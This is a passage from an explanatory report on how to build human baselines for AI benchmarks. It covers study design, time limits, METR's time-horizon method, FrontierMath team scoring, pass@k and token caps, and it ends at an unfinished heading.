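The researchers on team E may also have had contest training. The team included PhDs in computer science, and its listed credentials don't include contest results, but many researchers competed when they were young. Some of the people who wrote problems for *Riemann-Bench*, for example, have both a PhD and an IMO medal. If members of team E had medals too, the study was not comparing people with contest training to people without it.

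### Separating the profile from the team

A better study would treat contest training and research experience as two separate factors and recruit teams for all four combinations:

| | Strong contest record | No strong contest record |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics undergraduates | 4 teams | 4 teams |
| Research mathematicians | 4 teams | 4 teams |

Each contest-trained team then has a counterpart with similar education and no medals. The effect of contest training is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of research experience is the average difference between the rows. The organisers can also see whether medals matter more for undergraduates than for researchers, who may have had little contest practice for 20 years.

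Suppose that results for teams with the same profile have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, an invented but reasonable figure. With one team on each side, this variation alone gives the difference between two profiles a standard error of 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points. A true gap of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary difference between teams. With eight teams on each side, as in the table, the standard error falls to 3 points and the same gap would be clear.

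Paying 80 people, enough for sixteen teams of five, at Soohak's rate of $340 each would cost $27,200, about a tenth of the $260,000 that Son and colleagues set aside for problem writers. Finding 40 researchers who would take part for that fee is probably harder than finding the money. Sixteen teams is not an unrealistic number, though. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about 40 subject experts and exceptional mathematics undergraduates, in eight teams of four or five, had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions from FrontierMath. The benchmark's problems range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge Fields medallists. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but not the teams' combined score. The competition did not compare the undergraduates with the experts, though it would have been a good opportunity to do so.

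The organisers should also hold all the sessions in similar rooms with the same software. Within each of the four groups, they could randomly assign two teams to divide the problems and check each other's answers, and the other two to work in parallel. They could then measure the effect of strategy separately from the effect of training.

To test the mismatch explanation, the teams could hand in their answers after 4.5 hours and then continue with some of the harder problems for a week. The set should include a few problems from each researcher's own field, which every other team also attempts. If the researchers overtook the medallists only on those problems, and only in the longer session, that would be strong evidence that the format held them back. If they stayed behind on those problems even after the extra week, the explanation would be much less plausible.

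A simpler version would have the participants work alone. The 25 people in the Soohak study could have produced five individual scores per profile instead of one team score. That would have shown, for the same fees, how much people with the same background differ. Each person would probably finish fewer problems than a team, though, so the organisers would have to use a shorter test.

### What each profile is good for

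Few studies directly compare people trained in contests with people trained in research. Hendrycks and colleagues tested MATH on students, including an IMO gold medallist, but not on researchers, and *PhysElite* also used only students. The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a tenured mathematics professor recalls failing to make the US olympiad team at school. One career proves little, but it suggests that research does not depend on doing well in timed exams.

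Until there is better evidence, the safest way to choose a profile is by what its members have practised. IMO medallists are a fair reference for short, self-contained problems that people can solve in minutes or hours. The IMO covers only algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, without calculus, so that contestants need ingenuity more than advanced knowledge. A model that beats medallists on such problems is better than very talented people at a specific skill, but the result would not show that it can do research, or even that it knows what a mathematics graduate knows. The age of the medals also matters, because a university student who won gold at school may no longer be in training.

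Strong mathematics undergraduates are probably the best reference for a broad timed test like the 79 Soohak problems, because they have studied many subjects recently and many still take exams and enter contests. But if the test includes much graduate material, low scores may only show that they have not taken the relevant courses yet.

Research mathematicians are a fair baseline for problems in their own field when they have days or weeks to work and access to the literature. Outside that field, they represent mathematicians in general, which can be a useful baseline if the report describes it that way. The scores of Soohak's team E are a general baseline of this kind. A model that beat team E outperformed five well-educated people on a mixed exam, but that result would be a poor guide to how the model compares with specialists at their own work.

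A test suited to researchers would look more like the one First Proof (2026) ran in October. The project gave five AI systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, in fields from topology to statistics, and allowed each system 24 hours. Thirty experts graded the written solutions for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work, and a wrong answer scored lower than no answer. The best system solved nine of the ten, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven without additional software around it. A human baseline for that test would need a specialist for each problem who didn't already know the solution, and probably much more than 24 hours. Olympiad medallists would be unsuitable unless they had gone on to work in those fields.

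## Setting the clock for people

Organisers of a human baseline can fix the length of a session and count the problems people solve, as Son and colleagues did for Soohak, or they can let people finish and record how long they took, as METR does. Scores from the first method depend heavily on the session length, and the second method gives times only for tasks that somebody completed.

### Speed and power

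Psychologists who design tests distinguish speed tests from power tests. In a pure speed test, the items are so easy that anyone would get them all right given enough time, so scores differ only in how many items people finish. In a pure power test, some items are very hard, but everyone has time to try them all, and extra time would not change anyone's score. Most exams are somewhere in between.

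The choice of time limit can reverse a ranking. Suppose two people take a test of 20 problems. One spends 3 minutes on each problem and gets 70% right, and the other spends 6 minutes and gets 90% right. After an hour, the faster person has finished with 14 correct answers, while the slower person has tried 10 problems and got 9 right. After two hours, the slower person has 18 correct answers and leads by four. A model that solves 12 problems would beat the slower person in a one-hour session but lose in a two-hour one.

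Organisers can check how much the time limit affected the score by logging when each answer comes in. If correct answers are still arriving at a steady rate when the session ends, the limit has lowered the score. If they stopped an hour earlier, more time would probably have made little difference.

### What 4.5 hours meant

Each IMO paper, the Soohak session and the FrontierMath competition at MIT lasted 4.5 hours (270 minutes). The table shows the time available per problem.

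| Session | Problems | People | Wall-clock minutes per problem | Person-minutes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One IMO paper | 3 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| FrontierMath at MIT | 23 | 4 or 5 | 11.7 | 47 to 59 |
| Soohak | 79 | 5 | 3.4 | 17 |

A team at MIT had about three times as much working time per problem as a Soohak team, and an IMO contestant had over five times as much. Which limit was tightest also depends on how long the problems take. Seventeen minutes is plenty for the Soohak sample problem about a polynomial but far too little for the one about the Brieskorn sphere.

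People also don't spread their time evenly. Soohak's team B attempted only 38 of the 79 problems, which gave it up to 35.5 person-minutes per attempt, twice the nominal figure. Team C attempted 44 and had up to 30.7. These are upper limits because the teams also spent time on problems they skipped. If each member of team B had spent a minute reading each of the 79 problems, that would have taken 395 of the team's 1,350 person-minutes and left about 25 per attempt.

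How the team divides the work matters just as much. If five people share out the 79 problems, each has about 16 problems and 17 minutes per problem. If two of them independently try each problem, each person has about 32 problems and 8.5 minutes per problem. If all five try every problem, they have 3.4 minutes per problem. The total person-minutes are the same in all three cases, but someone who needs 15 minutes to solve a problem has enough time only in the first, unless the others can help solve it faster.

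Researchers sometimes have to estimate a time for each problem from the length of the whole exam. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* did this for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 15 questions in 180 minutes. It assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, with the rest spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives about 5 minutes for the shortest question and 24 for the longest, compared with 12 minutes each under an even split.

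METR also lengthened its times to account for questions that people get wrong. For OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, it divided the human times by people's 72% success rate. METR estimated that a strong contestant has about a 10% chance of answering the exam's last question correctly, so the same adjustment would increase its time from 24 minutes to four hours. Four hours may be a reasonable estimate of the question's difficulty, but nobody has been timed working on it for that long.

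### How METR times a task

METR measures times directly where it can. For most of its software tasks, the procedure is as follows.

1. The baseliner gets the same instructions and generally the same tools as the AI agent, and METR asks for the task to be done as quickly as possible. If the task has a graded score instead of a simple pass or fail, the baseliner aims for a target score.
2. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
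3. If it has no usable baseline, someone with relevant expertise estimates the length, for example from trial runs by staff or from similar tasks.

Suppose three people complete a task in 30, 45 and 160 minutes. The two kinds of average are

geometric mean = (30 × 45 × 160)^(1/3) = 216,000^(1/3) = 60 minutes

arithmetic mean = (30 + 45 + 160) ÷ 3 ≈ 78 minutes

Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because human times are roughly log-normal, so people take twice the typical time about as often as they take half. They also found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better. In METR's note on the limits of its method, one of the main authors estimates that arithmetic means would make the average times about 25% longer. Neither choice is wrong, but a company estimating the cost of the work should use the arithmetic mean, since it has to pay for the slow attempts too.

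METR used a fixed eight-hour session for RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks. Participants tried to get the best score they could in that time, and METR counts every task as eight hours long. A model succeeds if it reaches the average score of participants who worked for seven to nine hours. Participants could use AI tools, so that average may be higher than it would have been without them.

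METR's usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, so for tasks under a minute its staff used a web app that starts timing after the general instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found overhead on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes too, with people spending between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### Failed attempts

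Leaving out failed attempts can make a hard task look short. If the slowest of the three people in the example had given up after two and a half hours, METR would count only the times of 30 and 45 minutes, and the task's length would fall from 60 minutes to 37.

People fail often enough for this bias to matter. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 61% of human attempts in HCAST succeeded, and 79 of its 189 tasks had no successful attempt. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the bias is worst on longer tasks, where people often succeed less than half the time.

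Kwa and colleagues still dropped failed attempts, for two reasons. Estimating how people's chance of success on each task rises with time would have taken far more attempts. Many people also seemed to fail for reasons irrelevant to models, such as lacking the expertise, getting bored or moving on to a task that looked more profitable. When Kwa and colleagues counted failures and calculated the baseliners' time horizon as they would a model's, it came to only about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying baseliners for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low.

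An alternative is to treat the time spent on a failed attempt as a minimum. If a fourth person in the example gave up after four hours, including 240 minutes as a lower limit would raise the geometric mean from 60 minutes to at least 85. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The best figure is probably between the results of the two methods, because four hours of work without progress is evidence that a task is long, but some people quit for reasons that are hardly evidence of its length, such as better pay elsewhere.

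### From task times to a time horizon

METR combines the task lengths with the model's successes and failures by fitting a curve:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. METR's study of other domains puts the average β on its software tasks at roughly 0.6. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon has these predicted success rates:

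| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same curve reaches 80% at about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore more useful to anyone who needs reliable work. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

The 50% is an average across two-hour tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time evidently leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model.

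### Very long tasks

Human times are weakest for the longest tasks, where they now matter most. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have measured human times, one fewer than before, and the rest have estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* looked at the 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in this version that have human baselines, and none had a measured length above 18.5 hours.

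The shortage of long tasks also makes the results for strong models very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model could solve 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. That left few tasks to show where its success rate drops to 50%. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

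That notice refers to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times. Longer tasks leave more room to measure strong models, but these human times are estimated rather than measured, and timing people on tasks that take weeks would be extremely expensive.

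The growth trend is more robust to errors in the human times than any single horizon is. ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with several allowances for uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But if the human times are all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon changes by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had used stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

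### Is a minute always worth the same?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, they estimated how hard each task is for AI and allowed the added difficulty per doubling to vary with task length.

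They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts difficulty for AI. Outside that range, METR's straight line is close to correct. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time people spend on instructions may partly explain the weak relationship in the 2-to-30-minute range, since it lengthens short tasks without making them harder for a model.

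Nguyen and Fithian's curve also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's did, on all 12 measures they used. The improvement came largely from models of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals. The two curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the reanalysis barely changes recent horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

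They also calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons, so METR's chart may show the growth in ability well even where its human times are inaccurate. Future tasks are a more serious concern. There is no particular reason for the straight line to continue beyond 30 hours, and if it bends, the use of estimated human times would make the bend hard to interpret.

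### What people know before the clock starts

A recorded time also depends on how well the person knows the project. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean knowledge that an experienced employee has but that most outside experts lack and the task description doesn't provide. A maintainer fixing a bug may remember a similar one, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A newcomer has to find this out during the task, which adds to the recorded time.

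In METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR compared them on only a handful of problems, though, too few for a general conversion.

Assumptions about how familiar people are with the code can also affect the trend. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, uses estimated times for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They think part of the gap arises because the estimates understate how long the easiest problems take METR's contractors, which shortens the weaker models' horizons and makes growth look faster.

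Organisers have to decide whether to count preparation time. The researchers in Jaffe and Sherburn's study spent 4 to 16 hours reading before they began their tasks. Someone who reads for 16 hours and then works for 8 has spent 24 hours on the problem, or 8 if the clock starts after the reading. The shorter figure is better for comparing a model with an expert who already knows the field, and the longer one for comparing it with a newcomer.

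### One long task or many short ones

A long session can consist of many short tasks. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. By the same reasoning, the Soohak session was 79 separate tasks, many of them short, so matching team B would not show that a model can sustain 4.5 hours of connected work.

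Cotra suspects that this problem extends to real projects. Debugging a single failing test is hard to divide because each step depends on the previous one. A month of software work divides fairly well, and she suggests that many very large projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. But she doubts that any project divides perfectly, since people work better when they understand the whole project, and planning how to split six months of work might take two months.

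She therefore favours a colleague's proposal to measure long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. An hour of debugging would still count as about an hour, but a project that takes one programmer a year might count as much less than a year.

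## Turning team results into one human score

When several teams attempt the same problems, the organisers can summarise the results in more than one way, and the choice can decide whether people or the model score higher. Epoch AI held a FrontierMath competition at MIT in March 2025, and the results from that single afternoon gave human baselines ranging from 19% to 52%, depending on the method used. Those scores are out of date, since current models do far better on FrontierMath, but anyone who tests people in teams has to make the same choice.

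### The FrontierMath competition

According to Epoch AI's announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, the session ran from 12:30 to 5 pm, and Epoch reserved the right to select among applicants. Participants needed evidence of exceptional mathematical ability, such as a PhD or a very strong contest record as an undergraduate. Roughly forty participants formed eight teams. Most teams were about half undergraduates and half experts, although Epoch would have preferred all-expert teams.

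Seven of the 23 problems were general ones accessible to strong undergraduates, and 16 were advanced ones in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch dropped an eighth general problem because its author was competing. Epoch wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge, so it chose problems that needed less background or that suited the experts who had signed up. A random selection from FrontierMath would have favoured the model, which has some knowledge of every field. Even so, none of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced fields. Participants could search the internet and write programs, but they could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

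A team earned one point for each general problem it solved and two for each advanced problem. It also earned a point for each of the five categories (the general problems and the four advanced fields) in which it solved at least one problem. The prizes for the top three places were $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150.

These points decided the prizes, but the human baseline is the share of problems solved, and the two measures can rank teams differently. A team that solved five general problems would have earned 5 + 1 = 6 points and a score of 22%. A team that solved three advanced problems in three different fields would have earned 6 + 3 = 9 points and a score of 13%. Epoch chose this points rule because it did not want all the answers to be on the general problems. But the rule gave teams competing for the prizes good reason to spend time on advanced problems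 they might not solve, so the published percentages are probably a little lower than if every problem had counted equally.

### Five baselines from one afternoon

The teams solved between three and six problems each. OpenAI's o4-mini, set to medium reasoning effort, made one attempt at each problem and solved five. The last column gives the scores after Epoch adjusted them to match the difficulty of the full benchmark.

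| | Problems solved | Share of the 23 | Adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% | about 30% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% | – |
| Combined coverage | 8 | 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% | about 37% |

o4-mini solved more problems than the average team, one fewer than the best team, and three fewer than all the teams combined. At least one team also solved each of the five problems that o4-mini solved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five in a preliminary test.

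The average is the best guess at how another team recruited the same way would do. Epoch thinks the average somewhat understates what a team with all the necessary expertise could do, and that combined coverage is too high, so it estimated human performance on these problems at around 20% to 30%. That range is a reasonable judgement rather than a measured result. Epoch also says people might have done much better with more time. o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

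The best team's score is hard to interpret because luck alone will put some team on top. Suppose all eight teams were equally good, with a 55% chance of solving each of the eight problems that anyone solved and no chance on the other 15. The average team would solve 4.4 problems, but the best of the eight would solve about 6.3 on average. The real best team solved six, so its score is no evidence that it was stronger than the others. The best score also tends to rise with the number of teams, so it is a poor way to compare studies of different sizes.

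*STREAM (ChemBio)* sensibly recommends that developers briefly justify their choice of human figure if it is neither the mean nor the same measure they use for the model. By that standard, Epoch could report the 19% without comment, but would have to explain its use of the 26% or the 35%.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Epoch also wanted a human baseline for the whole of FrontierMath, which has a different mix of problems. The benchmark had three difficulty tiers at the time: roughly undergraduate, graduate and research level. In the competition, 17% of the problems were in Tier 1, 13% in Tier 2 and 70% in Tier 3, which comes to 4, 3 and 16 problems. In the full benchmark, the shares were 20%, 40% and 40%. Epoch therefore calculated the success rate in each tier and weighted it by that tier's share of the benchmark:

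adjusted score = 0.20 × Tier 1 rate + 0.40 × Tier 2 rate + 0.40 × Tier 3 rate

This adjustment raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%, and the combined coverage from 35% to 52%. Epoch could check the method because it had also run o4-mini on the full benchmark. The formula gave o4-mini about 37%, but its measured score was 19%. Epoch concluded that the adjustment might not be any good. It suspects that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than usual for those tiers, which is hard to correct afterwards.

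The small number of Tier 2 problems makes the method fragile as well. Three problems carry 40% of the weight, so each is worth 13.3 percentage points, compared with 5 for a Tier 1 problem and 2.5 for a Tier 3 problem. Five correct answers give about 37% only if one was in Tier 1, two in Tier 2 and two in Tier 3:

0.20 × 1/4 + 0.40 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 2/16 = 0.05 + 0.267 + 0.05 ≈ 37%

If o4-mini had missed one of those two Tier 2 problems, its adjusted score would have been about 23%.

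Epoch nevertheless suggested that the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath was somewhere between 30% and 50%. This range seems hard to defend because it relies on the same adjustment. If the adjustment inflated the human scores as much as it inflated o4-mini's, by a factor of about 1.9, the corrected figures would be roughly 15% and 27%, though the factor may differ between people and models. The simplest solution is to compare people and models on the 23 problems they both attempted and make no claim about the rest. Organisers who need a baseline for a whole benchmark should draw problems at random from each tier, and include more than three from any tier that carries much weight.

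Epoch tried one other version, using only the eight problems that require no more than an undergraduate background. o4-mini and the average team each solved about half of these, and the teams together solved 75%. This version avoids the weights, but each problem is worth 12.5 percentage points.

### Why combined coverage was so low

If each team had solved any given problem with probability 0.19, independently of the other teams and of which problem it was, the chance that at least one team solved it would have been

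1 − (1 − 0.19)⁸ = 1 − 0.185 ≈ 81%

The eight teams solved an average of 4.4 problems each, which makes about 35 correct answers in total. If those answers had been spread at random across the 23 problems, the teams would have solved about 19 problems between them. They solved eight, only two more than the best team alone, so they must have solved largely the same problems. On average, between four and five teams solved each of those eight.

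The problems differed greatly in difficulty, which would explain the overlap. Since the teams together solved everything o4-mini did, their adjusted 52% is only possible if they solved six of the seven general problems (all four in Tier 1 and two of the three in Tier 2) and two of the 16 advanced problems in Tier 3. Another eight teams of the same kind would probably have added very little. A longer session or specialists in the fields that some teams lacked might have added more.

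Some of the 15 unsolved problems may also have been faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that corrected 123 of the 300 problems in these tiers and removed five more. If the competition problems were typical, about ten of the 23 had an error. Not every error affects the marking, but when the reference answer is wrong, correct solutions are marked wrong and the problem looks impossible. Combined coverage is therefore worth recording even if it is not the main result, because it shows which problems nobody solved, and those are the most worth checking.

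### How precise are the scores?

A score based on 23 problems is imprecise. Treating them as a random sample from a large pool of similar problems, a standard 95% interval for a score p on n problems is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For o4-mini, p = 5/23 ≈ 0.217 and n = 23. The interval is centered at 0.258 with a half-width of 0.161, so it runs from about 10% to 42%. That range includes the average team's score, the best team's score and the teams' combined coverage. With one fewer correct answer, o4-mini would have scored 17% and fallen below the average team. Epoch called the two roughly on par, and the results don't justify a stronger claim.

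The human average is less precise than its 184 attempts (eight teams on 23 problems each) suggest, because the teams all faced the same problems and so the attempts are far from independent. Even if the 35 correct answers were spread as evenly as possible over the eight solved problems, variation between problems would give the average a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and an uneven spread would make it larger. To estimate more accurately how people do on problems like these, the organisers would need more problems, since adding teams would only improve the estimate for these 23. A margin of 5 points around a score of 22% would take about 260 problems, which is nearly all of FrontierMath and far too many for an afternoon.

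The comparison between o4-mini and the teams is a little more reliable than this suggests, because an unusually hard selection of problems would lower both scores. But o4-mini's score still depends partly on luck because it made only one attempt, and Epoch could have cheaply reduced that effect by averaging several runs.

### Matching the number of attempts

Combined coverage gives people eight chances at every problem. Epoch compares it to pass@8, whereas o4-mini had only one attempt, so comparing the teams' 35% with o4-mini's 22% is unfair. The opposite mistake, comparing a model's best result over many attempts with the average person's result, is just as easy to make.

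Researchers can score human teams the same way as models by applying the pass@k formula to teams, with n = 8 and c as the number of teams that solved the problem. Averaging the results over all the problems gives a human score for any number of teams from one to eight. Suppose four teams solved each of five problems, five teams solved each of three more, and nobody solved the remaining 15. This spreads the 35 correct answers as evenly as possible across the eight solved problems.

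| Number of teams (k) | Expected share solved by at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 8 | 35% |

With a less even distribution, the score would rise more slowly at first. The fair comparison for a score from k teams is a model's pass@k. This equalises the number of attempts but not the effort, since each team attempt takes four or five people 4.5 hours.

A model's repeated attempts also overlap in which problems they solve. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard problems each solved six. Together they solved eight, so the model's pass@2 was 17%, although each run scored 13%. If the runs had been independent, with the same chance of solving every problem, together they would have solved about 11.

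Eight different teams are arguably more like one run each of eight different models than eight runs of one model. A combined score for several models is useful if it is reported with the number of models and attempts. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once by October 2025. That is well above the teams' 35%, but it pools results from different models over many months, on a different selection of problems. It shows what AI models could collectively solve at the time, but it doesn't show that any particular model had overtaken the teams.

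The Leipzig collection of 100 research-level questions shows how much such totals depend on the number and kind of attempts. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* reports four stages of testing in 2026:

| Stage | Attempts at each question | Solved by the best model | Still unsolved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (May) | Five leading models and their five predecessors, once each | 44 | 41 |
| 2 (May) | Three models, 20 times each | 75 | 16 |
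| 3 (June) | Two slower models that reason at greater length, three times each | 88 | 2 |
| 4 (September) | Newer models in nine configurations, once each | 91 | 1 |

By the end of the third stage, models had made at least 76 attempts at each question, and at least one attempt had succeeded on 98 of the 100. The equivalent human score would be the number of questions that a large group of mathematicians could solve between them if someone who knew the answers picked out the correct ones, not the score of one mathematician working alone.

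The number of unsolved questions fell from 41 to 2 partly because of extra attempts, but the models and settings also changed. The first-stage models had no web search or code execution, for example, while one of the two third-stage models had both. The way contributors chose the questions also exaggerates the improvement. They could submit a question only if at most three of the five leading models in the first stage had answered it correctly, and many revised their questions after seeing the models' answers. Some questions probably got in because a model happened to fail that time, so the same models would likely have done better on a second try.

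The second stage gives a cleaner measure, since each model made 20 attempts under the same conditions:

| Model | Correct attempts (avg@20) | Solved at least once (pass@20) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 44% |

Claude Opus 4.7's score nearly triples if one success in 20 attempts is enough to count a question as solved. This change also reverses the order of the two lowest-scoring models. GPT-5.5 gained 23 points, but its attempts tended to succeed on the same questions, much as the human teams' did. It answered 27 questions correctly in every attempt and never solved 25 others. With a 52% chance on every question, it would almost certainly have solved them all within 20 attempts.

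In the fourth stage, the average configuration solved about 81 questions, the best solved 91, and all nine together solved 96. Weaker models in the second stage, which had 20 attempts each, had already solved two of the four questions that all nine missed. One attempt by a stronger model therefore can't always replace many attempts by a weaker one.

### Ten forecasters against ten bots

Like pass@k, combined coverage assumes that someone can tell which answer is right. Competition organisers can, because they have the answer key, but a group working on a real problem may not be able to. A stricter approach is to have each group choose one answer before anyone knows which is correct.

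Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which professional forecasters and AI bots estimate the probabilities of future events. It combines the estimates of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of ten bots into another. For yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. In the latest results, the professionals finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time, so the contest doesn't show which is better. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

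The choice of bots is as important as their number. According to Metaculus's analysis of the spring 2026 contest, the professionals answered 99 of the 297 scored questions, and Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on the others. This avoids the problem with FrontierMath's best team, because a bot that was lucky on the selection questions is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the 99 that count. Including every bot would not have been fairer, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

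The spring results also show that comparing individuals can give a very different result from comparing teams. The professional team won by only 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from a 4.87-point win to a 2.37-point loss. But in the individual ranking, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, partly because Metaculus ranked individuals by total score, which penalises anyone who skips questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions, but its average score per question would have put it fifth. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because the more individuals are ranked, the more likely it is that someone places too high or too low by luck.

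Bots also gain from working as a team. In the spring, the top bot trailed the professional team by 4.51 points, more than three times the bot team's gap, although the difference between the two figures could partly be noise. Comparing one bot with ten professionals would therefore have made the professionals' lead look much larger. A reader objected to the same kind of mismatch in the headline result of the Forecasting Research Institute's *how well can large language models predict the future*, which compared one model's forecast with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The median of several forecasts, from the same model or from several models, would have been a closer match.

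## What a token budget limits, and why it is not a clock

Giving people and models the same number of attempts does not limit how much work goes into each attempt. People usually have a time limit. Evaluators can limit a model's tokens, tool calls, elapsed time or spending, but each of these limits leaves something else unrestricted.

| Cap | What uses it up | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per response | One reply, including the reasoning before it | How many replies the model writes |
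| Total tokens per attempt | Everything the model writes, and often everything it reads | How long its programs run |
| Tool calls | Each program, search or file the model opens | How long it reasons between calls |
| Elapsed time | Generation, tools and waiting for a server | How much work goes on in parallel |
| Money | Tokens, at the provider's prices | How long the attempt takes |

### What happens at the limit

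When a model reaches its token cap, generation stops, usually without warning and even in the middle of a sentence. If the model is still reasoning then, there is no answer to mark. OpenAI warns developers that they may pay for reasoning tokens and get no visible reply. Evaluators normally mark such an attempt wrong, although a few hundred more tokens might have been enough to finish.

A model can score lower when its response is cut off than when it gives up. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that regularly tests new models on mathematics. One of its benchmarks gives models false statements to prove. A model gets two points out of three for admitting it can't find a proof, but none if its response breaks off.

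MathArena's instructions for time and money give the model more notice. Since August 2026, the prompt for two of its benchmarks has stated the maximum number of hours, the starting time and the deadline. The time includes tool use, and the model can run a command to check the current time. A late answer counts as wrong. A model that runs out of money gets a second message giving it a few more minutes to answer from the work it has already done, but the original deadline still applies.

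A model that knows the deadline may still miss it. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on games and web tasks that continue while the model thinks. In the board game Gomoku, with 10 seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the deadline in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates. Its first move took 12.5 seconds, so it ran out of time.

A faulty clock can also change what a model does. MathArena's code tool reported how long each program had run, but the figure for C++ programs was always close to zero. Gemini 3 Pro inferred that its C++ programs were timing out in under a second and started running them through the Python tool instead.

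Evaluators also have to decide how to count unfinished attempts. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. Agents finished only 61.7% of the RNA attempts, and the average score leaves out the rest. MathArena would have counted them as wrong. If 60 of 100 attempts finish and 48 are correct, leaving out the unfinished attempts gives a score of 80%, while counting them as wrong gives 48%. Wiedmann and colleagues report the completion rate separately, so readers can see how many attempts the average leaves out.

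Whether an agent finished also varied from run to run. Each agent configuration had five runs at each task, and in 42% of cases some runs finished and others did not. One timed run is therefore poor evidence that an agent can or can't do a task within the limit.

### Which tokens count

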